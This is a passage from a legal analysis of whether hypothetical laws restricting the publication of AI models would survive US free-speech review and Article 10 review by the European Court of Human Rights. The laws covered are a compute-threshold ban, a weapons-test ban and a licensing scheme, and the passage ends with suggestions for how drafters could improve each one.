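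The licensing law would probably survive too, and developers who had waited too long for an answer could sue only over the delay. The compute ban would still have to overcome the objections about interstate commerce and federal law.

### The weapons-test ban under Article 10

Suppose instead that a European parliament passed the weapons-test ban and Ash's developer took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. Coverage would probably be less of an obstacle than in the United States, and the judges would focus on whether the ban was necessary.

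Under *Animal Defenders*, a government would probably win on Cedar if its parliament had examined the tests, consulted researchers and considered alternatives. The developers of Ash and Birch would cite *Observer and Guardian*, since equivalents of their models are already public.

If the legislative record showed little debate, the developers would rely on *Hirst*. But the weapons-test ban is much narrower than the voting ban in that case, so this would weaken the government's defence less. National judges could also partly make up for the lack of debate by examining the ban carefully.

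Under *SC*, a British judge could not count the short debate against the government. Even if the developer won, the ban would stay in force.

### How drafters could improve each law

State legislators could improve the compute ban most by using the threshold only to decide which models need testing, and banning publication of only those that fail. This would allow 17 of the 20 models to be published. But it would give up the margin of safety against dangers that no test covers, and it might expose the law to strict scrutiny because the ban would depend on the information a model can provide. They could also limit the ban to distribution within the state, as New Jersey did with gun files. That would answer most of the objection about interstate commerce, but residents could still get copies from outside the state.

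The most useful change to the weapons-test ban would be to compare each model with other models already available to the public, not just with the internet. Ash and Birch would probably pass, leaving only Cedar banned, where the government's case is strongest. Congress would lose the chance to slow the spread of models like Ash, and would have to accept that several small increases in danger could add up to a large one. It could prevent that by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, but the ban would then gradually come to cover models no more dangerous than those anyone could already download.

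Congress should also require a review of the weapons-test ban every six months, because a foreign equivalent of Cedar could appear long before the two-year expiry date. Frequent reviews would cost money and make it harder for developers to plan. An exception for qualified researchers would help the ban survive strict scrutiny and Article 10 review, but every additional copy increases the risk of a leak, and a single leak could make the ban on that model pointless.

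The licensing law would have a reasonable chance under *Freedman* if it set a deadline, made a defined test the only ground for refusal, and required the government to go to court promptly and prove its case. But officials would then have less time and could no longer refuse a license when the evidence was unclear. The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help with biology lasted eight weeks, so a 30-day limit would sometimes force the government to sue on preliminary results or let the developer publish. A 90-day limit would leave time for a full trial but would be harder to defend as the short wait that *Freedman* requires.
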